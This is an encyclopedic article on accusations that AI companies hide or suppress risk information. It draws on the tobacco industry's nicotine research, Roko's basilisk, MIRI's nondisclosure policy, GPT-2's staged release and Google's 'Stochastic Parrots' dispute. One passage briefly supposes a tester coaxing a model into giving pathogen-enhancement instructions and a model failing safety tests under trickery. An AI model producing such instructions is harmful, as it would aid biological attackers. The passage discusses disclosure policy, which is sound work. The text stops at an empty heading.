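# Claims that AI risk is kept out of public discussion or hidden from the public

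## What is claimed, and what would show that something was hidden

Since about 2020, researchers, former employees, journalists and politicians have accused AI companies of keeping the risks of their technology out of public view. Some also accuse the funders and commentators who shape the debate. The risks range from everyday product harms, such as a chatbot's unsafe medical advice, to help with biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. The evidence is mostly contracts, dismissals, withdrawn papers, gaps in what companies publish, and delays between an incident and its announcement. Companies usually answer that they withhold material for security, competitive or legal reasons. Some people make the opposite accusation, that companies and campaigners exaggerate the danger because fear brings them money, attention or laws that suit them.

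### Three claims that travel together

The claim that "AI risk is being hidden" may mean that companies hide facts, that people who want to discuss risk are silenced, or that money and messaging steer the debate. People often cite evidence for one of these as if it supported another.

A company can hide facts only if it has some that the public lacks, such as a test result or an incident record. This is easy to suspect with AI because outsiders can't readily collect the data themselves. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders can do so for most scientific problems of global scale, whereas the companies that regulation might bind generate and control the data on social media, search engines and AI. That control gives a company the opportunity to hide something, but it doesn't show that any company has done so.

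A company can silence people even if they know no secrets. The best-known example is the exit agreements that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked departing staff to sign until 2024.

People can steer public discussion without keeping facts secret or stopping anyone from speaking. A policy article, for example, can present all the facts about its subject and still leave readers unaware of who pays its writers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes that charge against an article calling for science-based AI policy: five of its seventeen authors, among them Meta's vice president of AI research and several company founders, had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. In May 2026, a team of researchers in Ireland, the United States, Scotland and the Netherlands made a broader claim, that "Big AI" was capturing both the public narrative and the regulation of AI,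 as Information for Practice reported in *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat to rule of law* (2026). Funding records can support such a claim, but only together with some sign that the money changed what people heard.

### Five ways of not telling

Withholding, in the broad sense, means not publishing something one knows, whatever the reason. Most withholding is routine commercial confidentiality, such as a company keeping its training data private so that rivals can't copy its methods. A company may also withhold information for safety, because it believes there is an information hazard, a risk created by spreading true information. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2023 that it rarely published research on making AI more capable, to avoid speeding up progress.

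Suppression is narrower, and means an act intended to stop information or an opinion about risk from reaching people who would otherwise receive it. In 1983 the cigarette maker Philip Morris told a staff scientist to withdraw a paper that a journal had already accepted, which is suppression on almost any definition. Self-censorship involves no order. An engineer censors herself if she keeps her worries about a model off social media because she expects future employers to read them. Selective emphasis leaves true statements in circulation but gives some more prominence than others. The same Philip Morris scientist testified that his managers encouraged him to publish just one of his studies, which had found no withdrawal symptoms in rats when they stopped receiving nicotine.

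Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company ordered a paper withdrawn or a scientist had second thoughts. When the withdrawn paper surfaced in 1994, the Los Angeles Times (1994) could say only that its author had "inexplicably" pulled it, so a reader relying on that report could not have known which had happened.

### The companies, documents and contracts involved

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few of them because training such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That expense also keeps independent scientists from building a copy to check what a developer reports.

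Frontier developers usually publish a system card (some companies say "model card") when they release a model. The card describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The company writes the card and chooses most of what goes in, so cards differ a good deal in what they cover. Outside projects such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index score companies on how much they disclose.

A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract that forbids someone from revealing specified information. Technology firms use them routinely, and an NDA that protects source code or a customer list does not suggest that a firm is hiding a risk. The important details are how broadly the agreement defines the secret information, how long it lasts, and whether it allows reports to the authorities.

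A non-disparagement clause forbids a person from criticising a company, even with facts that are already public, whereas an NDA restricts what information they can share. A former employee under a non-disparagement clause may be allowed to describe a published safety test but not to call it inadequate.

An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests a developer's models or investigates its incidents. It is independent of the developer, but that independence has limits. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the companies themselves or evaluators under contract to test the final product are largely responsible for verifying safety. An evaluator who arrives for the final test does not directly see problems that came up earlier.

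### What developers know and policymakers don't

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contains the most widely reviewed statement on this gap. More than 100 experts helped to produce this synthesis of research, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they don't disclose much of this. Policymakers therefore "sometimes lack" evidence that would help them decide what to do.

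Training data is their main example. Companies have legitimate reasons to say little about it: intellectual property, competitive advantage and the security of the model. But their silence can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material, and it makes safety harder to check. Researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats, but an auditor who can't see the data can't judge whether a developer did this. Leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than anything the public can use. Almost no one outside the companies can see how they use these systems themselves, which is called internal deployment.

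Bengio and colleagues treat unequal information as a structural condition and do not accuse anyone. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those who commented on the work. Bengio and colleagues also report that several jurisdictions, including China, the European Union and the United States, have begun to introduce disclosure rules, incident reporting and protections for whistleblowers (insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to managers, officials or the public).

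According to the same chapter, developers can't always predict what a model will do, and the results of their tests before release often don't match its behaviour in use. So a company that has published nothing about a danger may be hiding a finding, or it may not have one.

### Four kinds of information management, and a tobacco laboratory

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe four ways a company could control what outsiders learn about risk. It could influence what research happens and how (information generation), control who sees the results inside and outside the firm (information visibility), shape how far people trust the evidence (perceived credibility), or avoid or limit any recognition that a risk exists (acknowledgement).

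One tobacco case shows all four. In April 1980 Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, and test the effects of nicotine on rats. The company wanted a substitute that would affect the brain like nicotine without harming the heart. The fullest account is DeNoble's sworn statement, *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D.*, for a lawsuit by the United States government against the tobacco companies. It is one side's evidence, given about twenty years after the events.

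The clearest interference with the production of information came on 5 April 1984, when DeNoble's manager, Jim Charles, praised his work, then told him to switch off the equipment, end the running experiments and kill the animals. The previous autumn, Philip Morris had considered moving the sensitive research to Switzerland or to a university, or firing DeNoble's team and rehiring them as outside contractors.

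From the start, the company had limited who could know about the work. For about two years the team could not discuss its work at the company's own research meetings, and the rats arrived at night or in the very early morning. Written reports went only to directors, their superiors and some managers in New York. When the team began to study acetaldehyde, a component of smoke that strengthened nicotine's effect on the rats, it had to use a code name, E-44.

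DeNoble's superiors asked him to critique statements by public health bodies that called nicotine addictive. He was to use his expertise but write as if he were an academic with no inside knowledge, leaving out everything the laboratory had found. He understood that the company wanted a reply ready in case somebody had to give one in public.

During a tour in November 1983, Shep Pollack, whom DeNoble believed to be president of Philip Morris USA, watched rats press a lever for nicotine and asked whether this meant the drug was addictive. A company lawyer, Fred Newman, told DeNoble not to answer. Philip Morris continued to deny publicly that smoking was addictive until October 1999.

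Ezell and Bucknall's scheme lists places to look for concealment or distortion. They write that AI firms "may have incentives" to do either, which is much weaker than finding that any firm did. Their analysis is not wholly independent of the Safety Report, since Bucknall led one of the report's chapters. They propose seven groups of remedies, including outside risk assessment, limits on confidentiality, changes to liability and protection for people who report risks.

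### Five questions for any claim

A resemblance to tobacco proves little about a particular AI company. Five questions get closer to the facts:

1. Did the information exist?
2. Who knew it?
3. What act kept it back?
4. What reason did those responsible give, and does it hold?
5. Did it come out anyway, and how?

DeNoble's paper gives firm answers to most of them, which is why it makes a useful standard.

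The information existed. DeNoble's group connected each rat to a pump that could deliver nicotine into a vein, and gave it two levers, only one of which worked the pump. The rats kept pressing for nicotine. Earlier studies had used food to induce the behaviour, which made their results harder to interpret, but this study used none. The group then gave some rats mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and those rats did not press for nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks nicotine's effects elsewhere in the body, kept pressing, so nicotine's effects in the brain were driving the behaviour. Reviewers for the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted the paper.

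Still, the finding was narrower than the claim that Philip Morris proved nicotine addictive and hid the proof. Other researchers had published at least three studies of rats giving themselves nicotine, and DeNoble's own results showed that it was a weak reinforcer, meaning that rats would not work as hard for it as for cocaine. The Los Angeles Times article *Scientists Say Nicotine Research Was Suppressed* (1994) reports that he told a congressional hearing in April 1994, "You cannot prove addiction from a rat," though he called the result a strong indicator.

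Senior people knew about DeNoble's work. A memorandum that Charles wrote in March 1983 records that reports of much of it went no lower than director and vice president because of its "sensitive nature". DeNoble also recalled briefing executives in New York, where one of them, Ross Millhiser, asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever to get nicotine". The memorandum is better evidence than this more famous remark, because a manager wrote it at the time, for internal use, when no lawsuit by DeNoble was in view. The date of the briefing is also unsettled, since DeNoble's testimony puts it in late 1982 and the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Lab* (1994) puts it in June 1983.

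The company approved the paper for submission in January 1983 but ordered its withdrawal that summer, and managers cancelled DeNoble's presentation at a scientific meeting. After leaving the company, he asked for permission to publish, which it refused in May 1985. He and his colleague Paul Mele presented related data anyway in April 1986, and a company lawyer wrote that they had broken the confidentiality agreement they signed on joining, which had no expiry date. After giving another talk in August, they received a second letter threatening action and withdrew the paper again.

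The company's defense is strongest on the reasons for the withdrawal. According to the Deseret News article *Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine*, Philip Morris stated in writing in 1994 that it had not censored DeNoble's research in general and that some of his nicotine studies had been published. That is partly right, since a first paper on nicotine's effects in rats came out in 1981. Steven Parrish, a senior vice president, added that DeNoble had changed his opinions over time and exaggerated his findings. Even Henry Waxman, the congressman who released the study, conceded that the company probably had a moral duty to publish it but not a legal one.

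Trade secrecy doesn't explain the withdrawal, because Philip Morris had cleared this same paper in January and it described no product. DeNoble said that drug companies hold research back all the time until they have their patents, but that this work "had nothing to do with the product". The legal danger, however, did change during 1983. Smokers were suing, their addiction was a central issue, and company lawyers spent about six months in the laboratory copying its records. DeNoble testified that when the laboratory closed, he heard that its work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation, though in the 1994 newspaper account he was told it was "strictly a business decision". He may be misremembering the reason, but that wouldn't change the sequence of approval, lawsuits, withdrawal and legal threats.

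A court later reached a similar view of the industry as a whole. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that tobacco companies had "suppressed research" and destroyed documents, although she found that the government had failed to prove that they deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Her headings, as Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids lists them in *Judge Kessler's Findings*, include one on the concealment of evidence that nicotine is addictive. An appeals court upheld the findings in part and vacated them in part, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al.*

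The paper did eventually come out, by luck. DeNoble had sent a draft to Jack Henningfield, a friend from his postdoctoral years who went on to work at the National Institute on Drug Abuse. In March 1994 David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration, mentioned a rumour that a tobacco company had run such experiments, and Henningfield remembered the draft. Within weeks Waxman had released the study, Philip Morris had waived the secrecy agreement at his committee's request, and both scientists had testified. The disclosure lag, which in AI cases is the time between a company learning of an incident and the public learning of it, was about eleven years here. The surgeon general had already pronounced nicotine addictive in 1988 without the paper's help, but the public lacked a good piece of evidence during the years when it would have counted most.

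### Two traps

DeNoble's story is known because the attempt to suppress it failed. The same is true of every known case, so a list of cases can't show how common suppression is. Ten known cases could come from ten attempts that all failed, or from a thousand attempts of which one in a hundred failed. The number of known cases may depend more on how willing employees are to talk than on how honest companies are.

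Tobacco is a partial exception, because litigation opened the industry's files. *INDRA* (2026), which describes a search tool for such archives, gives the example of the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", a training programme in the industry's messages. Searching for that name returns 2,936 documents, none of them written for the public. Searches on nicotine addiction for *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's once-secret papers, returned more than 40,000 results. Archives of that size let researchers find concealment that worked for decades, but no comparable archive of an AI company's files is open to them. Litigation was also a slow way to learn what the tobacco industry had hidden. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists devastating harm to public health among the consequences of waiting for the courts, and argues for openness about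 AI companies' internal risk assessments before it comes to litigation.

The other trap is to treat missing evidence as proof. Silence supports a charge of concealment only to the extent that a company with something to hide is likelier to stay silent than a company with nothing to hide. In Bayesian terms, the odds of concealment change by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{something to hide})}{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{nothing to hide})}$$

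A missing document is informative when there was a definite reason to expect it, as two examples with invented numbers show. Suppose 90% of companies with an alarming internal result would keep it quiet, and 80% of companies with a dull result would do the same out of habit. Silence is then only about 1.1 times as likely after an alarming result as after a dull one, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from it. But suppose companies have promised a system card, and 50% of those with a bad result would release the model without one, compared with 5% of the others. A missing card is then 10 times as likely after a bad result.

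Some accusers skip this step and count every outcome in their favour. If a company publishes no test results, they say it is covering up. If it publishes reassuring results, they call them a whitewash, and if it publishes alarming ones, they say it is advertising how powerful its product is. Any of these may be true of a given company, but someone who would accept all three is no longer making a claim that evidence could count against. The 1994 rumour was a better claim because it alleged a particular kind of experiment at a tobacco company, and once Henningfield had supplied the names, anyone could ask the authors or the editor of *Psychopharmacology* about it. If the editor had never received such a paper, that would have been strong evidence against the story.

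## Withholding research as a precaution, 2010 to 2019

The first people to keep ideas about AI risk from the public were among those most worried about AI. They said that some ideas could harm readers or speed up a dangerous technology, whereas Philip Morris was worried about lawsuits when it withdrew its nicotine paper.

### The deleted post on LessWrong

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a community blog where people often discussed AI and the theory of rational choice. He imagined a future superintelligent AI with good aims. It would want to exist as soon as possible, so it might commit itself to punishing people who had known about the risks to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their spare income to reduce them. Even before the AI existed, the threat would influence anyone who reasoned that the AI would carry it out, so people who had read the argument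 were the most likely targets. The argument became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. Roko meant it as a reason not to build an AI of this kind.

Most commenters rejected the argument, according to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*. Once the AI existed, punishing people for old decisions would use up resources and gain it nothing. Roko had relied on an unusual decision theory, invented by LessWrong's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which agents who can predict each other's reasoning may cooperate, or perhaps threaten each other, across time. Even under that theory, the threat would work only if the human had very detailed knowledge of the AI, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth had it.

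Yudkowsky nevertheless deleted the post and the discussion below it, and banned the subject for several years. In an angry comment at the time, he said that the post could give people nightmares (Roko had mentioned someone who was already having them) and that thinking about such threats in enough detail might give a future AI a motive to carry them out. He later wrote more calmly on Reddit that he had never believed Roko's version but that some variant of it might work, and that he saw no reason to leave the post up because nobody could benefit from reading any of them.

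These accounts are only just compatible. In the 2010 comment, Yudkowsky already doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he also called Roko's idea the kind of "genuinely dangerous thought" that takes cleverness to produce, so a reader could easily have concluded that he thought the argument was sound. He has since conceded that he should have made his disagreement clear.

The ban was an act of suppression, and it failed. A few months later an anonymous editor wrote on RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, that the blog's users believed in the basilisk. Yudkowsky had removed the rebuttals along with the argument, so users who thought it was nonsense couldn't explain why on their own site, and RationalWiki remained the main source for years. One commenter in *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022) recalls that it ranked high in Google's results, where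 journalists looking up LessWrong would find it. By 2014 the story had reached the webcomic xkcd and the magazine Slate. When Yudkowsky objected to RationalWiki's version, a user replied in the LessWrong thread *Today's xkcd* that he could hardly complain after censoring the discussion for years.

### Bostrom's list of hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced terms for this kind of worry. He limited "information hazard" to risks from the spread of true information, so a bad argument that gives people nightmares doesn't count. Yudkowsky's defence therefore has to rest on the unknown variant of the argument that might have been right.

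Bostrom named more than two dozen types of hazard. Several bear on AI, although the examples in this table are new:

| Type | What creates the risk | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific data | A model's weights, the numbers that make it work |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | The news that a certain training method works |
| Attention hazard | Pointing to something already known | A press release about a model's use for fraud |
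| Development hazard | Progress in a field that yields dangerous capabilities | Theory that helps others build a more powerful AI |
| Intellectual property hazard | A rival firm's getting hold of a firm's secrets | A competitor's copying a training method |

He also listed an "artificial intelligence hazard", the danger from a program's own cleverness, which doesn't depend on publication. Another entry, the signalling hazard, comes close to self-censorship, because able researchers may avoid an important subject that attracts cranks so as not to be taken for one.

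The list includes dangers to the public and dangers to a firm, so a company that withholds something as an "information hazard" hasn't yet said who would be hurt. Bostrom himself thought the best response to a hazard was often to do nothing. He warned that clumsy suppression backfires, citing *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He added that policies restricting information "have often served special interests".

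### Plans to publish less

OpenAI's founders were discussing secrecy within weeks of starting the organisation. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, emailed his co-founders about an article on the dangers of open AI research. According to the article, AI might advance suddenly, and safe AI might be harder to build than unsafe AI. If so, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough computing power to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Elon Musk, another co-founder, replied "Yup".

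This exchange became public eight years later because Musk sued OpenAI. His complaint called the company a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). OpenAI (2024) published the emails on 5 March to show that he had agreed to less openness, and UPI (2024) reported the release the same way. The main text of OpenAI's post leaves out the end of Sutskever's sentence, where he wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* includes that part.

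OpenAI chose which old emails to publish while defending itself in court, so this one needs some care. It is still good evidence that the safety argument predates 2024, because Sutskever made it privately, before OpenAI had much to sell. The missing clause is just as informative, because it shows that the early openness had a practical reason that would eventually stop applying.

OpenAI announced the general policy well before 2024, in its public Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. OpenAI wrote there that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In the same sentence, it said it expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter therefore gave a reason for withholding research on how to build powerful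 AI, but not for concealing its dangers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, went further in November 2018 by making its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because publication would help safety in some specific way. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI the first prominent organisation to no longer publish all of its findings openly.

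MIRI worked on basic questions, such as what it would mean to aim a powerful AI at a goal. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018), then the institute's executive director, explained the worry about publishing its results with two comparisons from mathematics. Interval arithmetic, a way of computing that keeps track of rounding errors, makes calculations more trustworthy but can't make anyone's AI faster. If MIRI's results turned out like that, the institute should spread them widely. Probability theory doesn't by itself let a computer recognise a cat, but researchers relied on it when they invented the machine learning that does. If MIRI's results were more like probability theory, publishing them could help people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of result one had, and concluded that long delays before publishing made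 sense.

He also had reasons that had little to do with danger. Researchers had been shying away from ideas that might prove risky to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Writing papers also took time, and few outsiders found the early work useful. But he expected withholding research to have "substantial" drawbacks, because the institute would find it harder to recruit, to get criticism from other scientists, and to show donors that its work was worth funding.

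The donors' problem is the hardest to solve, because under this policy MIRI would have published nothing whether it had a dangerous insight or none at all. It announced the policy openly, so it misled nobody about the existence of unpublished work. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment was useful partly because others could see what followed from it. A change of direction followed. In 2018 Soares had argued that outreach was not the best use of the institute's time, but by 2024 its plans centred on policy and outreach. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, a reader welcomed the change.

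### GPT-2

OpenAI put its Charter into practice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and declined to release the full version. It had built GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. Larger versions generally wrote better, so OpenAI released them from smallest to largest over nine months:

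| 2019 | Parameters | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No training data |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help researchers detect machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on risks and benefits |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) set out OpenAI's reasons and findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with automated abuse. It delayed their release to allow time to study these risks and for the public to get used to machine-written text. During the delay, four universities studied the models, and OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns.

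It found some people discussing misuse, but nobody carrying it out. Those people showed little technical understanding, and their interest had declined by the middle of May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the February announcement. This makes it a small example of Bostrom's attention hazard, since OpenAI's warning had drawn attention to the model among the people OpenAI was worried about.

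This is fairly weak evidence that the full model was safe to release. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that skilled groups, such as those backed by states, are hard to observe and wouldn't plan in public forums. Also, for most of the nine months people had only the smaller versions to misuse, so a lack of misuse was little evidence of how people would use the largest one.

Outsiders tested the delay more directly by building the model themselves. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version, partly to show that a malicious person could do the same. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated it but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. By November OpenAI had accepted part of the Brown students' point, saying that withholding the last version would no longer stop anyone determined to get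 such a model.

Some critics thought there was little worth withholding. Richard Socher, chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he argued that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness, because researchers needed the tools to build defences.

The harsher charge was that OpenAI had delayed the release for publicity, since a model too risky to share makes a better story than another research paper. OpenAI did announce its decision to the press and got coverage. But it had predicted this kind of restraint in its Charter the year before, and after the announcement it spent months on research agreements and monitoring that a publicity stunt wouldn't have needed. It also published findings that made its original warning look exaggerated. None of this settles the motive, because people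 can believe in a danger and also enjoy the attention it brings them. An internal document from early 2019 would be better evidence either way.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now agrees with the critics that the danger was overstated, but not with their view of OpenAI's motive. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credits it with leading the company to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each. This account of the mistake is flattering to OpenAI. Still, the mistake did little harm, since people waited nine months for a text generator and OpenAI had told them what it was holding back and why.

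### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw and publish it after the company has had time to fix it. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security field's term for this practice. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, replied that the delay in security is often only about a month.

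Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the comparison is misleading. They propose asking whether publishing a piece of research would help people who want to cause harm more than it would help people trying to prevent it.

How much attackers gain from publication depends on whether they could have found the information anyway and whether they could use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they didn't already know about the problem, if a good solution exists, and if they can get it to everyone who needs it. Disclosing software flaws tends to favor defenders, because attackers would often find the flaw themselves, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how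 to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security.

They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned that way, nobody would hold anything back, so researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That weakens one argument for releasing GPT-2 at once, but it doesn't fully answer the Brown replication, because the students also showed that an attacker with modest resources could build the model without help.

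The test gives quite different answers for two kinds of information that companies now describe as sensitive.

Suppose a tester gets a model to write working instructions for making a virus spread more easily. Few attackers could have worked these out alone, but many more could follow them. Defenders would need a vaccine or treatment, which might take years or never arrive; there is still no vaccine for HIV. Publishing the instructions would therefore help attackers more than defenders. The tester can instead send them privately to the developer and health authorities.

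A developer might learn only that its model failed a safety test, giving dangerous answers in, say, 30% of attempts to trick it. If that result is published, an attacker learns that the model is worth trying but still has to find the trick. Customers can decide whether to keep using the model, other developers can check their own, and regulators can ask what the company is doing about the failure. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can fix it for everyone at once. There is a case for delaying publication until it has done so, as with a software flaw, but not afterward. The case for delay lasts longer when people have already downloaded the model, because the company can't recall it.

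Some failures involve no attacker. News that a chatbot gives unsafe medical advice, for example, clearly helps patients without helping criminals. Shevlane and Dafoe leave such defects out of their main analysis, although they suggest in an appendix that their analysis is relevant to them. They also leave out benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as public control over science. Counting these benefits would strengthen the case for publishing failed tests.

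A developer can usually say that a model failed, and how badly, without revealing the techniques that worked. The precaution that researchers defended in the 2010s therefore does little to justify withholding the failure as well. MIRI's research is harder to classify, because Soares couldn't tell whether a given result would help make AI safe or make it powerful.

### The same precaution in 2026

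Anthropic restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* describes Mythos as "highly capable" and "tightly controlled". Withholding a model is more like withholding a method than a test result, because people could misuse the model itself. How well the precaution works depends on the kind of misuse. If a model is good at finding software flaws, giving it to defenders first lets them write patches before attackers catch up. Altman similarly argues for using capable models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. A head start helps less against a new pathogen, because nobody can write a patch for it. In either case, a company can restrict a model and still publish its safety test results.

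Restricted access also works only as long as the model doesn't leak. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights, which leaked after 12 days.

Commercial motives are harder to separate from safety concerns than they were in 2019. When OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition as well as safety. In his 2026 principles, Altman says that the company may sometimes have to trade users' freedom for society's resilience, but he doesn't repeat the Charter's point about sharing safety research.

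Outsiders have also lost a way of checking such decisions. Two students could rebuild GPT-2 and show how much OpenAI's caution had achieved, but building a frontier model now costs too much for students and most attackers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a partial remedy, a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model. Researchers who found something unflattering would then have less reason to fear that the developer would cut off their access.

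## Company review of research on AI's harms, 2020 to 2025

The people best placed to find faults in a frontier model often work for the company that sells it. These companies review their researchers' papers before publication, as most firms with laboratories do, and removing trade secrets is a normal part of that review. But since 2020, researchers at Google and OpenAI have accused their employers of blocking or softening work because it made the company or its products look bad.

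### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The best-known case began in 2020 with a paper about large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word. Its authors included Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The subject was close to Google's main business because companies use such models in search engines and digital assistants (Fortune, 2020).

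In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big a language model should get. They argued that training ever larger models uses a great deal of energy, and that the people who suffer most from climate change are among the least likely to benefit from the models. They also objected to gathering text from the web in bulk, because nobody can check a collection that large, and because some groups post far more than others, so models pick up and repeat those groups' prejudices. They called them parrots because the models string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Readers tend to assume that someone meant what a fluent text says, so they trust it too much. Bender and colleagues recommended weighing environmental impact and financial cost before building a model, documenting training data carefully, and putting more research into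 alternatives to larger models.

The studies behind the paper were already public. UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) called the paper an exhaustive review of the literature. The dispute was about whether Google's employees could publish these conclusions under the company's name.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces two internal emails, one from Gebru to a staff mailing list and one from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. In two months, the PR and policy staff sent her only requests for updates. Her manager's manager then told her, at a meeting called with a couple of hours' notice, that "it has been decided" that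 she must retract the paper by 27 November. When she asked what was wrong with it, she learned that her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she couldn't know who had written them. She replied in detail and got the same order.

In an email that he later put online (MIT Technology Review, 2020), Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline. Google required two weeks for review, and the authors submitted the paper without waiting for an answer. The reviewers then found that the paper ignored too much relevant research. It discussed the environmental impact of large models but left out later work on making them more efficient, and it raised concerns about bias but left out recent ways of reducing it.

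These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Gebru could have told the press office two months ahead that a paper was coming, then submitted the finished draft with only a day's notice. Dean didn't dispute that the critics were anonymous to her, and he listed her demand for their names among her conditions for staying. He also wrote that he and Megan Kacholia, a vice president, had made the decision, so it is undisputed that managers tried to stop the paper.

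Dean's scholarly objections may have been fair, but authors usually deal with missing references by adding them, and Gebru wrote that she was already working on a revision plan. According to Fortune (2021), Google executives also offered her the option of removing the Google authors' names instead of retracting the paper. The same readers would then have seen the same supposedly incomplete paper. The offer makes sense if Google's main worry was having its name on the paper, either because the work was weak or because it was embarrassing, and the emails are consistent with either reason. The offer also makes the episode look less like an attempt to keep the argument from the public and more like an attempt to remove Google's authority from it, which Ezell and Bucknall would class under perceived credibility.

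Google and Gebru also disagree about whether she resigned. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020), she told Kacholia that she would plan to leave after a transition period unless there was more discussion of the paper. VentureBeat reported that Gebru says she never offered her resignation. She says Google fired her for her email to the mailing list, which had urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for the results. Google said it had accepted and expedited her resignation, according to the Reuters story that ran as Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). By saying "expedited," Google conceded that it made her leave at once, when she had threatened to leave later and on a condition.

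The paper came out anyway, at a conference on 10 March 2021. In a talk that September, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) credited four Google co-authors besides Gebru. The published paper does not name three of them and lists the fourth, Mitchell, as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". An undated copy of the publisher's page for Bender and colleagues shows the figures 493 and 216,683, which are probably citations and downloads. Most academic papers get far fewer of either, and the dispute must have attracted many of the readers.

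### The "sensitive topics" review

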